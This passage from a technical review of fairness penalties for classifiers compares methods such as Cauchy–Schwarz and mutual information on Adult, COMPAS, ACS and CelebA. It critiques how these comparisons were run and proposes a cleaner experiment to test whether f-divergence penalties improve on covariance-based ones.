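| ACS income, gender | 0.103 | 0.813, 0.010 | 0.819, 0.008 |
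| ACS income, race | 0.101 | 0.813, 0.006 | 0.808, 0.008 |
| ACS travel time, gender | 0.083 | 0.654, 0.003 | 0.657, 0.002 |
| ACS travel time, race | 0.093 | 0.650, 0.008 | 0.652, 0.006 |
| CelebA, gender | 0.517 | 0.624, 0.005 | 0.651, 0.010 |
| CelebA, age | 0.417 | 0.668, 0.024 | 0.653, 0.013 |

The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty was better than the simpler penalty on both accuracy and parity in five of the ten cases. The difference was large only in the two COMPAS cases, where the simpler penalty left a third to a half of the original parity gap. This may be because equal average scores don't ensure equal decisions, a problem that comparing whole distributions would correct, or because the simpler penalty's weight was too small. In the other eight cases, both penalties reduced the gap to 0.025 or less. On CelebA, both also lowered accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points.

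The paper also compares more measures on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap | Gap in true positive rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.856 | 0.165 | 0.084 |
| Difference in average scores | 0.824 | 0.013 | 0.202 |
| HSIC | 0.829 | 0.027 | 0.185 |
| Mutual information | 0.818 | 0.007 | 0.125 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.801 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| Distance covariance | 0.823 | 0.048 | 0.124 |
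| Cauchy–Schwarz | 0.833 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

Maximal correlation and distance covariance are zero only under independence, but both gave lower accuracy and a larger parity gap than the difference in average scores, the weakest measure in the table. The researchers attribute maximal correlation's poor result to its neural estimator, which made training noisy. A KL penalty, tested separately, had a parity gap of 0.028, but the paper doesn't give its accuracy.

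Cauchy–Schwarz stands out mainly for its small gap in true positive rates. The penalty does not target true positives, so the small gap could depend on the settings that cross-validation happened to select.

Each row of the table shows a single setting, so the table doesn't show which method is most accurate at a given gap. In the paper's trade-off curves, Cauchy–Schwarz has the smallest parity gap at most accuracy levels. On Adult, its gap rises sharply only at about 85% accuracy, compared with about 82% for the other penalties. The penalty weight still has to be chosen carefully, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the gap on Adult from 0.067 to 0.028.

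### Weaknesses that the comparisons share

In all four papers, the researchers tested their own method and concluded that it was the best or among the best. This may have biased the comparisons, because people usually know how to tune their own method better than a competitor's. Results for the same measure can also depend heavily on who runs the test. On the Adult dataset, for example, maximal correlation beat the alternatives in *Rényi Fair Inference* but had the lowest accuracy of any penalty in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. The first paper used an exact formula for discrete variables, while the second used a neural network.

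The test sets are often too small to measure the differences between methods reliably. Zhong and Tandon tested on 2,165 people from COMPAS and 1,459 from Law School. Even with groups of equal size, the standard error of the parity gap could reach about 0.02 on COMPAS and 0.03 on Law School. Repeating the training with new seeds doesn't capture this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test people. The Cauchy–Schwarz experiments capture it better because they use ten different splits of the data.

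All four papers use Adult, and three also use COMPAS. Fabris and colleagues describe problems with the labels in both datasets. Most of the sensitive attributes are binary, and the main results concern decisions at one threshold. The experiments therefore provide the least evidence about scores used at many thresholds and attributes such as exact age, the cases where covariance is weakest in theory.

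The evidence supports a narrower claim than Zhong and Tandon's. With neural networks, penalties computed from bounded scores often work better than a penalty on the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the distance from the decision boundary. It remains uncertain whether an f-divergence improves on the difference in average scores. The strongest sign that comparing whole distributions can improve on that difference comes from a result on the COMPAS dataset, which used a divergence that is not an f-divergence.

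### An experiment that would test the claim

A proper test would separate the surrogate from the measure of dependence. It would train the same network with at least four penalties:

- covariance with the distance from the boundary;
- the difference in average scores;
- the same difference after a steep sigmoid, which is closer to the decision;
- an f-divergence between the groups' score distributions, estimated by a critic that receives individual scores.

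The researchers would choose the f-divergence and its estimator before seeing any test results. Each penalty would get the same number of tuning runs and its own range of λ, from values with no visible effect to values that produce the same decision for everyone. The researchers would use validation data to choose the settings. The main result would be accuracy on new people at fixed parity gaps, such as 0.05 and 0.02, with the lottery and separate thresholds for each group as reference points. With 10,000 test people in each group, the standard error of the gap would be at most 0.007.

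Comparisons should also test the same models on the tasks for which theory predicts a difference. The outcome would be the largest parity gap over all thresholds for scores, and the largest gap over many age bands for age, including bands that the penalty did not use. For several attributes, every method should receive the same combinations of groups, so that a stronger measure doesn't rank higher just because it had better inputs. Census data from several states would show whether the ranking holds in new populations.

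Artificial data with a known answer would make failures easier to interpret. Example A can serve as a lending problem if its scores are the true probabilities of repayment. The best unconstrained classifier then has an accuracy of 0.70 and a parity gap of one third. The difference in average scores is already zero, so penalizing it would not reduce the gap. The best classifier with no gap rejects half of the people in group A whose repayment probability is 0.6, and has an accuracy of 0.67. An f-divergence penalty should get close to this if its critic works and the data include an irrelevant random feature that lets the classifier distinguish between those people. A second artificial dataset, in which the groups' scores differ only in their average, would show whether the f-divergence penalty reduces accuracy when a covariance penalty is enough.

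If the f-divergence did better than the steep sigmoid on real decisions at the same gap, that would support the claim that it gives better models. If it did better than only the distance-based covariance, its advantage would probably come from the better surrogate. If it did better on example A but not on real data, the patterns that covariance misses would matter less in those datasets than they could in theory.
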